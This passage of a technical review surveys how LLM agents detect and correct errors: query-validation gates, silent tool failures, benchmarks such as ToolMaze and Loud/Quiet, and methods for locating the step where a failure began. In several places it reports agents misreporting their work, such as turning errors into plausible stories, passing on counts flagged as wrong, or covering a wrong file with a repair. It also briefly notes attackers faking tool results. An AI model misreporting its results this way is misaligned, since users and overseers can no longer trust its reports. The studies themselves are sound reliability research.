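Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations out of date. To isolate ERASER's contribution, they kept the rest of QueryAgent and changed the correction method. The scores are F1:

| Correction method | GrailQA | GraphQ |
|---|---|---|
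| ERASER | 60.5 | 50.8 |
| Original error message | 43.7 | 35.3 |
| Review prompt without examples | 38.5 | 30.2 |
| Review prompt with examples | 48.0 | 40.1 |

The two review prompts were adapted from earlier systems. Compared with the original error message, the prompt without examples lowered F1 by about 5 points, which fits the 2023 experiments on self-review. The prompt with examples raised F1 by 4 to 5 points but was much longer.

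ERASER's lead over the original error message, 16.8 points on GrailQA and 15.5 on GraphQ, is the paper's most important result, but the comparison combines the effect of detecting errors with the effect of giving advice about them. Most triggers depend on memory, and in many of those cases the tool has no error text to pass on. For example, a triple with two new variables would simply return a result, so without ERASER the model may not learn that it made an error. The lead therefore doesn't show that the same errors would go uncorrected if a program detected them and reported them in plain words. Later experiments that varied only the message have not always found that elaborate guidance works better.

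In a manual check of 200 GrailQA questions, the program had intervened on 86 (43%), and about 26 of those (30%) were "completely corrected". That is 13% of the whole sample, roughly in line with the gain in F1, which also counts partial improvements. In the other 60 or so runs, the guidance did not lead to a complete correction.

Runs that went wrong also seem to have gone wrong repeatedly. The rules fired 8,059 times. If that count covers the 6,763 questions of the GrailQA development set, and 43% of them needed help, the rules intervened almost three times on average in each question that needed it.

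Every flagged step in the sample contained an error. The chance of flagging a correct step, f in the earlier formula for checking a single step, was therefore about zero, so there were no needless corrections to do harm. Huang and colleagues describe their detection as conservative, and most of the triggers concern plain facts, such as whether a variable exists. Empty results are the exception, but GrailQA's questions come from queries that have answers, so a query that returns nothing is nearly always wrong. On a company's database, where the true answer is sometimes "none", the same trigger would raise some false alarms. The results of the manual check also don't include how many errors the rules missed.

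### QueryAgent and its rivals

The comparison with other systems covers four test sets. GrailQA and GraphQ consist largely or entirely of questions that combine relations in ways absent from the training data, or use unfamiliar ones. WebQSP has simpler questions from Google's query logs, and the part of MetaQA used here has questions about films that take three steps through the data. The F1 scores are:

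| System | GrailQA | GraphQ | WebQSP | MetaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system trained for the task | 83.4 | 57.7 | 79.6 | – |
| Best prompted system, up to 100 examples | 53.5 | 35.8 | 60.5 | 96.5 |
| AgentBench, one example | 30.5 | 25.1 | 26.4 | – |
| QueryAgent, one example | 60.5 | 50.8 | 63.9 | 98.5 |
| QueryAgent with GPT-4 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 99.9 |

AgentBench is a collection of tests for agents, and its knowledge-base agent also builds queries step by step. QueryAgent scored about twice as high as that agent, but only part of the gain came from correction. With ERASER switched off, QueryAgent still reached 43.7 on GrailQA, 13 points more than AgentBench's agent, so the toolset, the ranking of relations and the prompt must have contributed nearly as much as the guidance.

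QueryAgent's lead on WebQSP depends on leaving out one version of KB-BINDER, one of the prompted systems. That version searches the training set for similar questions to use as examples, which can raise KB-BINDER's score there by up to 20 points and would put it ahead. Huang and colleagues left it out because it needs the whole annotated training set, whereas QueryAgent needs one example. On GraphQ, where similar questions are less useful, the search made KB-BINDER worse.

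Newer systems have beaten these scores. Wang, Jedema and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Query Generation with Constraint-guided Large Language Agents*, used GPT-4o without any training for the task. Their system reached an F1 of 86.3 on the same GrailQA questions and about 76 on GraphQ when it wrote SPARQL. It first collects possible query conditions from the data around the entities in the question, then discards any that match nothing. This use of empty results removes part of a query before the model builds on it, whereas QueryAgent advises against the part only after the model has added it. The two systems used different models and different methods for matching entities, so the comparison can't show which use of empty results is better.

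Training has also improved a lot. *GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to an F1 of 89.5 on GrailQA. Rewarding the model only for its final answer gave 86.1. The other 3.4 points came from feedback on individual steps during training, when a copy of the model that could see the correct next action scored the model's output. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had no such training, scored 76.3 on a sample of 200 GrailQA questions with a similar set of tools. A model that has learned the toolset presumably makes fewer of the mistakes listed in QueryAgent's trigger table, and a strong general model probably does too. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with ERASER switched on, so their results don't show how much a better model gains from the rules.

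### Cost per question

Each cell gives the average per question on GrailQA, GraphQ and WebQSP, in that order:

| System | Seconds | Database queries | Model cost in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BINDER | 51 / 84 / 139 | 3,298 / 2,114 / 8,145 | 1.0 / 2.4 / 1.7 |
| AgentBench | 40 / 65 / 70 | 7.4 / 7.2 / 7.2 | 3.4 / 3.5 / 3.8 |
| QueryAgent | 17 / 15 / 13 | 5.2 / 6.2 / 4.7 | 1.9 / 2.1 / 1.4 |

KB-BINDER has the model write whole queries at once and then tries thousands of candidates against the database until one runs. QueryAgent keeps a single candidate and repairs it as it goes, so it needs only about five queries.

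The drawback is that QueryAgent resends the instructions, the worked example and the history so far to the model at every step. At the prices Huang and colleagues used, 1.9 cents per question would buy about 12,700 tokens of input, while the question itself is perhaps a dozen words. They list long prompts as one of the method's limitations, and on GrailQA the model calls cost nearly twice as much as KB-BINDER's.

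Huang and colleagues argue that ERASER saves money overall, because a timely correction prevents several pointless steps later. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the cost of QueryAgent without ERASER. The comparison with AgentBench doesn't show this either, since the two systems also differ in their tools and prompts.

### Moving the rules to other systems

Huang and colleagues also added ERASER to AgentBench's agent. F1 rose from 30.5 to 38.5 on GrailQA, from 25.1 to 35.6 on GraphQ and from 26.4 to 32.0 on WebQSP. The method therefore works outside QueryAgent's own loop, though the gain on GrailQA was only half as large as in QueryAgent. In preliminary tests, the AgentBench agent had made things up on 35% of questions, which leaves many failures with other causes.

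They also tested QueryAgent on a different kind of database, using WikiSQL, where each question concerns a single table. They wrote an SQL version of the toolset with four functions, which read a column, add a condition, choose the answer and run the query. QueryAgent got 72.5% of the answers right with ERASER and 67.0% without it. The best earlier prompted system they compared it with, which used 32 examples, got 65.6%.

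The gain of 5.5 points is roughly a third of the gain on GrailQA, though one is measured in accuracy and the other in F1. There are at least two likely reasons it is smaller. A query on one table needs only a few steps, so there is less history for the memory to check. SQL engines also reject some mistakes that SPARQL engines let through, so the plain error message may already contain most of what the guidance would add.

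### Where the rules run out

A developer has to write the guidance for each toolset. Rules about `add_fact` are no use to an agent that edits files or books flights, and even moving from SPARQL to SQL required new functions with different arguments and errors. Huang and colleagues reply that writing the guidance takes little expertise, because a message only has to describe the problem and some possible solutions, and that review prompts with examples also need manual work. Both points are fair for a toolset with eight functions, but the triggers are probably harder to write, because the developer has to know which combinations of feedback indicate which mistake. An agent with hundreds of tools, many of them from other companies, would need far more triggers, and a change to a tool could make an old rule wrong without anyone noticing.

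The method also depends on informative feedback. If the environment reports only whether the final answer is right, or the model writes the whole query at once, there are no intermediate results to compare, so the rules have little basis for telling errors apart. Huang and colleagues expect the method to help little in such cases.

Perhaps the most serious gap is silent errors, and Huang and colleagues describe two kinds. In the first, the model leaves out an operation. If the question asks how many ships a company built and the model adds the right triples but never calls `add_count`, the query returns a list of ships, and no trigger matches. In the second, the model chooses a wrong relation that still returns something, like "location" in the Panthers example. They found the second kind especially common on WebQSP, and regard choosing the right relation as one of the main obstacles for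 both trained and prompted systems.

Later work suggests how large this gap can be. In *GGC* (2026), which corrects SPARQL queries after a model has written them, 78% of the first model's wrong outputs had errors of meaning and only 21% had errors of syntax. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) tested a rule much like QueryAgent's most basic one, which retries whenever a query returns nothing. On questions about the protein database UniProt, the rule caught 80% of planted faults but only 2.5% of the mistakes in agents' real final answers. This is probably because agents that see an empty result change the query before they finish, so most of the remaining mistakes are in queries that return something.

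## Which errors the environment exposes and which it hides

An environment reports an error only when an action breaks a rule that some program checks. Databases check a query's syntax and sometimes its names, but not whether it matches what the user meant to ask. Developers can add checks before an action runs or after its result comes back. How many errors these checks catch depends on what information they have to compare.

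### Four checks, from cheap to thorough

Tomczak (2026), in *CYGNET*, describes a gate for agents that query a Neo4j graph database in Cypher. A query has to pass four checks before it reaches the real database:

1. Pattern matching searches the query's text for labels (Cypher's entity types), relationships and properties, and compares them with the schema. It takes about 0.05 milliseconds but can miss names inside nested queries.
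2. Parsing turns the query into a tree according to Cypher's grammar. This takes about 2 milliseconds and catches broken syntax, bad names in nested queries, and values of the wrong type, such as text where the schema has a number.
3. Neo4j's planner works out how it would run the query, without running it. Since the planner belongs to the database, it also understands newer syntax that the gate's parser can't read.
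4. Trial execution runs the query on a mirror database and then undoes any changes. The mirror has the real schema and constraints but only one made-up entity per label and one relationship per type. It exposes errors that appear only when a query runs, such as a missing parameter.

The gate normally stops at the first failure, so a bad query takes a median of 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 5.6 for the full sequence.

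As an example, take an invented schema in which `PLAYS_AT` links a team to an arena and `BASED_IN` links a team to a city. A user asks how many seats the Florida Panthers' arena has, and the correct query is:

```
MATCH (:Team {name: 'Florida Panthers'})-[:PLAYS_AT]->(a:Arena)
RETURN a.capacity
```

Each row below makes one mistake in it:

| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| `(a:Arean)` | Pattern matching finds no such label and suggests `Arena` |
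| A missing bracket | The parser rejects the query |
| `{name: $team}`, with no value for `$team` | The planner accepts it, but it fails on the mirror |
| `[:BASED_IN]->(a:Arena)` | The gate rejects it, because `BASED_IN` leads to a city |
| `[:BASED_IN]->(a)` | It passes, and the result is blank because a city has no capacity |
| `RETURN a.opened` | It passes and returns the year the arena opened |

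Tomczak tested the gate on template queries for nine schemas, some of them with a deliberate error:

| Error | Queries | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | 63 | 100% |
| Violated constraint | 41 | 100% |
| Name that is not in the schema | 18 | 100% |
| Wrong but valid label or relationship, both ends of the path labelled | 88 | 100% |
| Wrong but valid label, no relationship in the query | 48 | 48% |
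| Wrong but valid label or relationship, one end unlabelled | 42 | 0% |
| Wrong but valid property | 63 | 0% |

The 48% comes from a side effect. If a query replaces `Arena` with `City` and then retrieves the capacity, the gate detects an error because cities have no such property. If the query retrieves only the name, which both have, the gate finds no error.

The 0% for properties is a limit that no better parser could remove. Arenas have both a capacity and an opening year, so both queries obey every rule in the schema. The mistake is a mismatch between the query and the question, and the gate never receives the question. Tomczak treats this as the boundary between structural errors, which break the database's rules, and semantic errors, which produce a valid query for the wrong thing. (Tomczak's conclusion describes the swapped property differently, as one that belongs to another label.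 A program could catch that kind by tracking which properties go with which label.)

The 0% for unlabelled ends is partly an engineering gap, because a program could work out from the schema that `BASED_IN` leads to a city and that cities have no capacity. But if the query asked for `a.name`, it would return the city's name, and the mistake would again be one of meaning, essentially the same as the "location" error in the Panthers example.

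The gate raised no false alarms on the 1,135 test queries, but only about 770 of those were valid, and Tomczak generated them from the same schemas that the gate checks against. Of 683 valid queries written by other people, the gate wrongly flagged 39 (5.7%), all of which used newer Cypher syntax than its parser supports. The gate has a rule that lets the planner override the parser in such cases, but by default the gate stops at the first failure, which may be why the rule didn't help.

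The made-up data in the mirror also limits what trial execution can show. Empty results triggered about a quarter of QueryAgent's corrections, but on a database with one dummy team, an empty result isn't evidence of an error. A new record that duplicates a real one would presumably also pass, since the mirror doesn't contain the original.

### Most wrong queries run without an error

Tomczak also tested the gate, together with a model that repairs rejected queries, on 2,348 questions from a public benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 14.7% of them wrongly, but only 0.6% of its queries failed to run, so about 96% of its wrong answers came from queries that the database accepted. Across five Google models, the gate and repairs changed accuracy by between −0.01 and +1.35 percentage points.

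Gemma 4 26B's accuracy rose by only 0.04 points, even though 19.3% of its queries failed to run. The most likely explanation is that most of the repaired queries ran but still didn't answer the question.

*ErrorLLM* (2026) examines SQL queries that GPT-4o wrote for 1,534 questions. About 44% of the queries were wrong, and database error messages revealed 2.95% of these, or about 20 out of 677. Fixed rules that compared each query with the schema raised the share to 6.5%. Neither method flagged a correct query, so a database error is excellent evidence of a mistake, but its absence is very weak evidence that the query is right.

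### Tools that report falsely

In these examples, the database at least ran the query it received. Other tools sometimes carry out a different request from the one they were given, or return false information, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Public APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, often accept a mistaken request without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 research APIs with requests containing plausible mistakes. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Of the 14 whose page sizes could be tested, six returned fewer records per page than requested, with no notice. Three dropped a filter if its value contained a typo. All of these replies carried the normal code for success.

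*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, traces silent failures to the whole chain from agent to wrapper to service. If a wrapper cuts a list short without a warning, the agent may tell the user that the list is complete. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, found a similar problem in 385 faults from real agent software, where weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the cause.

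An explicit error can also be false. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a timeout that occurs after the server has completed the action but before its reply arrives. An agent that tries again may book the same flight twice. Checking whether the first booking went through doesn't always help, because some systems return old data for a while after a change.

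Coding agents get much of their feedback from tests, which can fail on correct code or pass on faulty code. A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) points out that a failure then no longer implies a defect, and reports that tests written by models were often flakier than a project's existing ones. An agent that assumes such a failure is a defect may change correct code. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), three models struggled to identify flaky tests by reading them, apparently because the test code often lacked the necessary information. Rerunning the test on unchanged code is a more direct check, but a test that rarely fails may need many runs.

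Incomplete tests cause the opposite problem, since they pass when something is wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a personal assistant with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. All of them kept passing during most of its silent failures, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of those failures. Sometimes the model had turned an error into a fluent, plausible story for the user. A false pass also ends correction. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026), models edited the code of a drawing while another model judged the picture, and the editing stopped if the judge accepted a wrong picture.

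An attacker may also manipulate a tool's results. This is harder to detect than an accidental error because an attacker who knows the checks can make a false result pass them. Dip and colleagues list such a "consistent lie" among the things their method can't catch.

### ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure what agents do when a tool's output is wrong but raises no error. One of them, ToolMaze (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *When Tools Fail*), has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as finding a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result. The tasks have four levels of complexity. At the simplest level, only one tool can do each step, while the other levels offer alternative tools or whole alternative routes.

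Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either explicit, such as a "not found" error, or silent, and it affects either only the first call to a tool or every call to it. Silent faults include physically impossible values, contradictions, missing fields and irrelevant replies. The program returns the same prepared response to every model. If a step has several possible tools, the fault goes to whichever one the agent picks first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

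Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of possible tool failures and told the model to consider whether each result made sense. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed, with the result for the warning prompt after the arrow:

| Model | No fault | Silent fault, first call | Silent fault, every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
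| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 8.0 → 14.8 | 8.5 → 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 3.3 → 9.5 | 2.3 → 6.0 |

When a fault affects only the first call, an agent can get the right result by calling the tool again. Agents mostly failed anyway, which suggests that they didn't notice the problem or didn't act on it. Even with the warning, recovery rates averaged 37 points lower after silent faults than after explicit ones.

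*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) directly measures whether agents notice faults, which ToolMaze doesn't. Its benchmark, Loud/Quiet, has 24 tasks in which a simulated user makes several requests in a row, and it introduces one fault per run. A "loud" fault is a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, each with an error message. A "quiet" fault alters the tool's result by changing a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. The underlying data stay unchanged, and later calls work normally.

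A separate model, which did not know whether there was a fault, then read the agent's response and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of the runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of those with a quiet one. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. If they were equally prone to false alarms in the runs with quiet faults, they actually detected about 44% of those faults.

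The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and both kinds recovered about equally often. All six are well behind the best current models, and three pairs are too few to say much about reasoning models in general.

Quiet faults hardly changed the final state of the simulated systems. After a quiet fault, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs of the same task. But the final state doesn't show every error. If an agent reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the user, the account stays the same but the user has the wrong figure.

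Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling one pair of models to check each result, but detection of quiet faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. ToolMaze's warning, which helped some models a lot, was longer and also told the model what to do if it couldn't complete a step. ToolMaze's faults may also be easier to spot, since a negative stock count is absurd but a figure that is 30% too high often isn't. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested a better way of delivering error messages, which raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors but had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet.

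### Making a silent error visible

A silent error becomes visible when a program compares the result with something else, such as assertions, which are conditions that any correct result should meet. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses a program to derive assertions from fault-free runs. If a price was positive in every recorded result, the program asserts that it must be positive. It also derives assertions about which fields are always present, which values a category can take and which of two dates comes first.

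On ToolMaze's silent faults, these assertions flagged 79.6% of the corrupted results and 1.39% of the correct ones. An earlier version that checked only the format flagged 55% of the corrupted results and 18% of the correct ones. The learned assertions did less well on faults designed from Wu's list of real failures by someone who hadn't seen the assertions. They caught about 46% of these faults, including 25 of 30 in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

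A cross-check asks the same tool a related question whose answer must fit the first. Dip and colleagues use one for counts. If N is the count that the service returns, A the earlier conditions and C the last one, then

$$N(A \text{ and } C) + N(A \text{ and not } C) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. The agent asks for human liver samples but misnames the tissue filter, so the service ignores it and returns all 120. The program then asks for human samples that are not from the liver, and the service ignores the filter again and returns 120. The two counts should add up to 120, but they add up to 240, which shows that the filter isn't working.

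Each such test takes two extra queries but no extra model call. It can raise a false alarm if the data change between queries or if some samples have no recorded tissue, since those samples may count as neither liver nor non-liver. It also misses faults that affect all three counts in the same way. In one experiment, a service matched word stems instead of whole words, and the test raised no alarm in 36 tasks, although 32 of the answers were wrong.

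When the service publishes its list of parameters, an even simpler check is to reject any request that uses a name not on the list. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, and 89.8% of the answers were wrong. This check alone cut the share of wrong answers to 21.0%, and most of the answers became correct.

Checking an answer against a second source helps only if that source doesn't share the first one's fault. In Dip and colleagues' own benchmark, sending the same request twice left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as with no check, because the service repeated its mistake. They also had the program recount by another route whenever a check failed. On new kinds of fault, this gave 79 right answers and 102 wrong ones, 49 of which the program had marked as verified.

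The usual way to check for errors of meaning is to have a model judge whether the query answers the question. *SQLens* (2025) combines such judgements with signals from the database, because databases are better at exposing wrong values and models are better at spotting faulty logic. But judges also make mistakes. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examined gpt-4o-mini, which a company was already using as a judge. In a sample drawn mainly from queries it had flagged, the judge had rejected 77% of the correct ones. It often treated only the codes A to D as valid and faulted queries whose results included others, such as "E" and "z". Hiding the results from the judge cut that rate to 7% but raised the share of bad queries it missed from 14% to 60%.

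The table compares several of these checks. The SQL rates for GPT-4o and the trained detector are calculated from the precision and recall in *ErrorLLM*.

| Check | Tested on | Errors flagged | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database error messages | GPT-4o's SQL | 3% | 0% |
| Format only | ToolMaze's silent faults | 55% | 18% |
| Learned assertions | ToolMaze's silent faults | 80% | 1.4% |
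| Judge that sees the results of a cross-check | Wrong counts | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o's SQL | 29% | 25% |
| Small model trained to detect SQL errors | GPT-4o's SQL | 76% | 15% |
| gpt-5.4-mini as judge | The company's SQL | 64% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B as judge | Experts' reference SQL | 85% | 7.5% |

The tests differ too much for a ranking. The 85% is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues looked for errors only in queries that at least one of their four judges had flagged. Even so, they found likely errors in 27 of 106 expert-written reference queries, so some queries that count as wrong on such a benchmark may be right.

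Because most steps are correct, even a 15% false-alarm rate can make most flags false. If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, only about one in five of the trained detector's flags would be correct, compared with three in four for the learned assertions. Using several judges can reduce false alarms if the program acts only when they agree. Liu and colleagues' three best judges agreed on 90% of cases, leaving the other 10% for a person to review.

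Flagging the error may still not be enough. In Dip and colleagues' benchmark, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. A warning that the count had failed a cross-check lowered this only to 70.1%, and many agents mentioned the warning but reported the number anyway. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count couldn't be determined, the share of wrong counts fell to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the failed number lowered the share to 1.7%.

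Newer models also need more than a warning. A warning alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models still answered wrongly more than half the time. The warnings also lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, while withholding failed numbers did not lower it.

Although the open models rarely reported a wrong count under silent faults, their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. In nearly all the remaining runs, they told the user only that the count couldn't be determined.

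## Finding the step where an error began

A check can show that a result is wrong without showing where the mistake happened. The agent may have made the mistake several steps before a tool reports an error. The steps in between can all succeed because each one correctly processes the wrong input it was given. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed agent runs, gives fetching the wrong data as its example of an early mistake that spoils everything after it.

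### A wrong file at step 2

Suppose a company asks an agent for its 2025 sales by region (the data are invented):

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | `sales_2024.csv`, `sales_2025.csv`, `stores_2025.csv` |
| 2 | Load `sales_2024.csv` | 1,200 rows |
| 3 | Add up each store's sales | Totals for 40 stores |
| 4 | Load `stores_2025.csv` | 42 stores, each with its region |
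| 5 | Create an empty total for each region | 4 regions |
| 6 | Add each store's sales to its region's total | `KeyError: 'Tampa'` |

The Tampa store opened in 2025, so the 2024 file has no sales for it. The error message appears at step 6 and mentions only Tampa, so the obvious repair is to skip any store without sales. With that change the code runs, but the agent reports the 2024 figures as those for 2025. This is worse than no repair, because it removes the only visible sign of the mistake. To get the right figures, the agent has to load the 2025 file and redo steps 3 and 6.

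### Which step counts as the origin

The usual test for an origin step is a what-if question: if the agent had acted correctly at this step and continued from there, would the run have succeeded? Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, look for the earliest wrong step that passes this test:

$$\hat{t} = \min\{t : \text{step } t \text{ is wrong, and correcting it makes the run succeed}\}$$

Step 2 passes the test. Step 3 doesn't, because the agent added up the file correctly. Step 6 fails if a correction can change only that step's code, but passes if the agent may respond to the error by going back for the right file. The agent could also have noticed at step 4 that it had 42 stores but totals for only 40. Choosing the earliest wrong step gives step 2.

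That rule doesn't settle every case. If the agent had also left out a region at step 5, correcting either mistake alone would still give a wrong report, so no single step would pass. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a set of origin steps. Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, departs slightly from their own definition, because when several steps qualify it compares how directly each one explains the failure.

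Some early mistakes do no lasting harm. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run, an earlier benchmark had listed a web-browsing agent's failed step as the cause of the failure. But the system recovered from that step by switching to a file-reading agent, and failed only later, when it made up a file path. Recovered mistakes are common. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, found errors in 36.9% of the research runs that ended successfully.

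Chance also complicates the test, since a model may succeed on a second try without any correction. Strictly, the test is whether correcting the step makes success more likely than a plain rerun does. Human annotators usually judge this by reading the log, which is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, or 62.5 hours in total for 170 runs.

### From reading the log to judging repairs

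The simplest automatic method is to give a model the whole log and ask which step was decisive. One variant is to show it the log one step at a time, and another is to have it repeatedly narrow the log to the half that contains the error. All three come from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step.

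Deng and colleagues tested these methods with three 2026 models. The models found the exact step in 15 to 18% of runs when they read the whole log, 22 to 27% when they read one step at a time, and 32 to 38% when they narrowed the search by repeated halving. But when they read the whole log, their answer was within one step of the labelled step in about 46% of runs. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern and think models confuse the step that introduced an error with a neighbouring step that passed it on.

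AgentRx, the system built by Barke and colleagues, gives the model evidence about individual steps before asking for a verdict:

1. It converts the log to a standard format.
2. It writes general constraints from the tools' schemas and from any company policy.
3. At each step, it adds constraints based on the task and the results so far.
4. It checks each constraint that applies to the step, either with code or by asking a model, and records every violation with its evidence.
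5. A model reads the run, the violations and a list of yes-or-no questions about error types, then names the decisive step and its type.

In one AgentRx example, a shopping agent reports that 11 T-shirts are available. AgentRx counts the available T-shirts in the tool's output and records that the numbers don't match. For the sales task, a suitable constraint would require any sales file the agent loads to cover the year in the question. The agent breaks this constraint at step 2, four steps before the crash.

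With GPT-5, AgentRx raised the share of correctly located steps from 30% to 43% on customer-service runs and from 52% to 62% on a mixture of other tasks. The gains were only 2 to 4 points on runs of a web-and-file system and on cloud-incident runs. On the incident runs, the list of questions without any constraints gave the best result. These figures come from the best setting for each set of runs, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains. Even the cheaper option, writing all the constraints at once, raised the cost from 5 to 18 cents per run.

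A real violation can still lead to the wrong step being identified as the start of the error. In one run, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF, though it had not. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the mistake.

DeFA is designed to avoid this by tracing how information moves between steps. It links each tool request to its result, and each result to the later steps that use it. In the sales run, two chains lead to the crash, one from the sales file (steps 2 → 3 → 6) and one from the store list (steps 4 → 6). DeFA looks for suspicious steps, traces where their inputs came from and where their outputs went, and has a model choose among the connected steps. It processes long logs one segment at a time, with summaries of the other segments.

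An error may begin partway through the chain of steps that leads to a wrong answer. In one Who&When task, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The retrieved table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and counted the eleventh film instead. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the origin of the error.

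Deng and colleagues tested whether the links themselves helped by removing them from the final decision while keeping the same candidate steps. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83% of runs, so most of DeFA's errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

SIRCA, Jiang and colleagues' system, starts from the user's complaint. If there is no complaint, it uses a substitute based on the task's failure. In their example, an agent assumes at step 5 that a parameter is 40, reuses that value at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user then objects that the value in the configuration is 42. SIRCA labels step 5 as the origin of the error, step 12 as propagation and step 20 as the place where the error appeared. It also has labels for recovered errors and for actions the agent should have taken but didn't.

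A model then proposes up to four repairs and estimates how fully each would resolve the complaint. The program deletes the repaired steps from its graph of the error's path and calculates how much of the connection to the complaint this removes. It prioritises a combination of repairs that removes at least 80% of the connection and scores at least 0.65 out of 1 for resolving the complaint.

This avoids rerunning the agent, which is useful if a rerun would be expensive or would repeat a real action such as sending an email. But the repairs are untested. Deleting step 6 from the sales run would cut every path to the wrong report, just as deleting step 2 would, so SIRCA has to rely on a model to judge which step introduced the error and which repair would be enough. On 50 telecoms runs with real complaints, it found more of the labelled origins than two simpler methods, but only about 20% of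 the steps it named were correct, compared with 23% for the others.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent on new tasks that could trigger the same mistake. For the sales agent, these might involve other folders with files from several years. If the agent is tested on at least three new tasks and repeats the mistake in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent treats the mistake as a habit. A developer can then judge whether the problem is worth fixing, though the result doesn't prove that the mistake caused the original failure.

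### How often the diagnosis is right

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model has to find every labelled error in a run, including errors that didn't decide the outcome. The main score, joint accuracy, counts an error only if the model gets both its location and its type right. In Who&When, by contrast, the model has to find only the decisive step, and errors aren't labelled by type. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor from 2026, adds type labels.

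| Test | Method and model | Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Original paper | 2025 | 14.2% | – |
| Who&When, 126 shorter runs | GPT-5.5, whole log | 2026 | 45.2% | – |
| Who&When, 126 shorter runs | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whole log | 2026 | 45.2–50.0% | – |
| Who&When, 126 shorter runs | SIRCA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | November 2026 | 44.4% | – |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | October 2026 | 52.7% | – |
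| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | October 2026 | 80.3% | 41.0% |
| AgentRx, customer service | AgentRx, GPT-5 | 2026 | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| TRAIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 11% (joint) | |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.5, repeated search | September 2026 | 20.7% (joint) | |

Accuracy on Who&When has more than tripled since 2025, but the best systems still miss the exact step in about half of the runs. The 80% on Who&When Pro comes from an easier test, in which experimenters planted the errors and runs average only 7.5 steps. DeFA found the faulty step in just 17% of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps. On Who&When Pro, accuracy in identifying the type of error is about half the accuracy in finding the step, so a system can often find the faulty step and still misidentify the error.

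Results depend on the set-up as well as the model. *CATCHBENCH* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the whole-log tests in the table with each step cut to 1,500 characters. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 could open the logs with tools, and it scored 51.6% on the same 126 runs.

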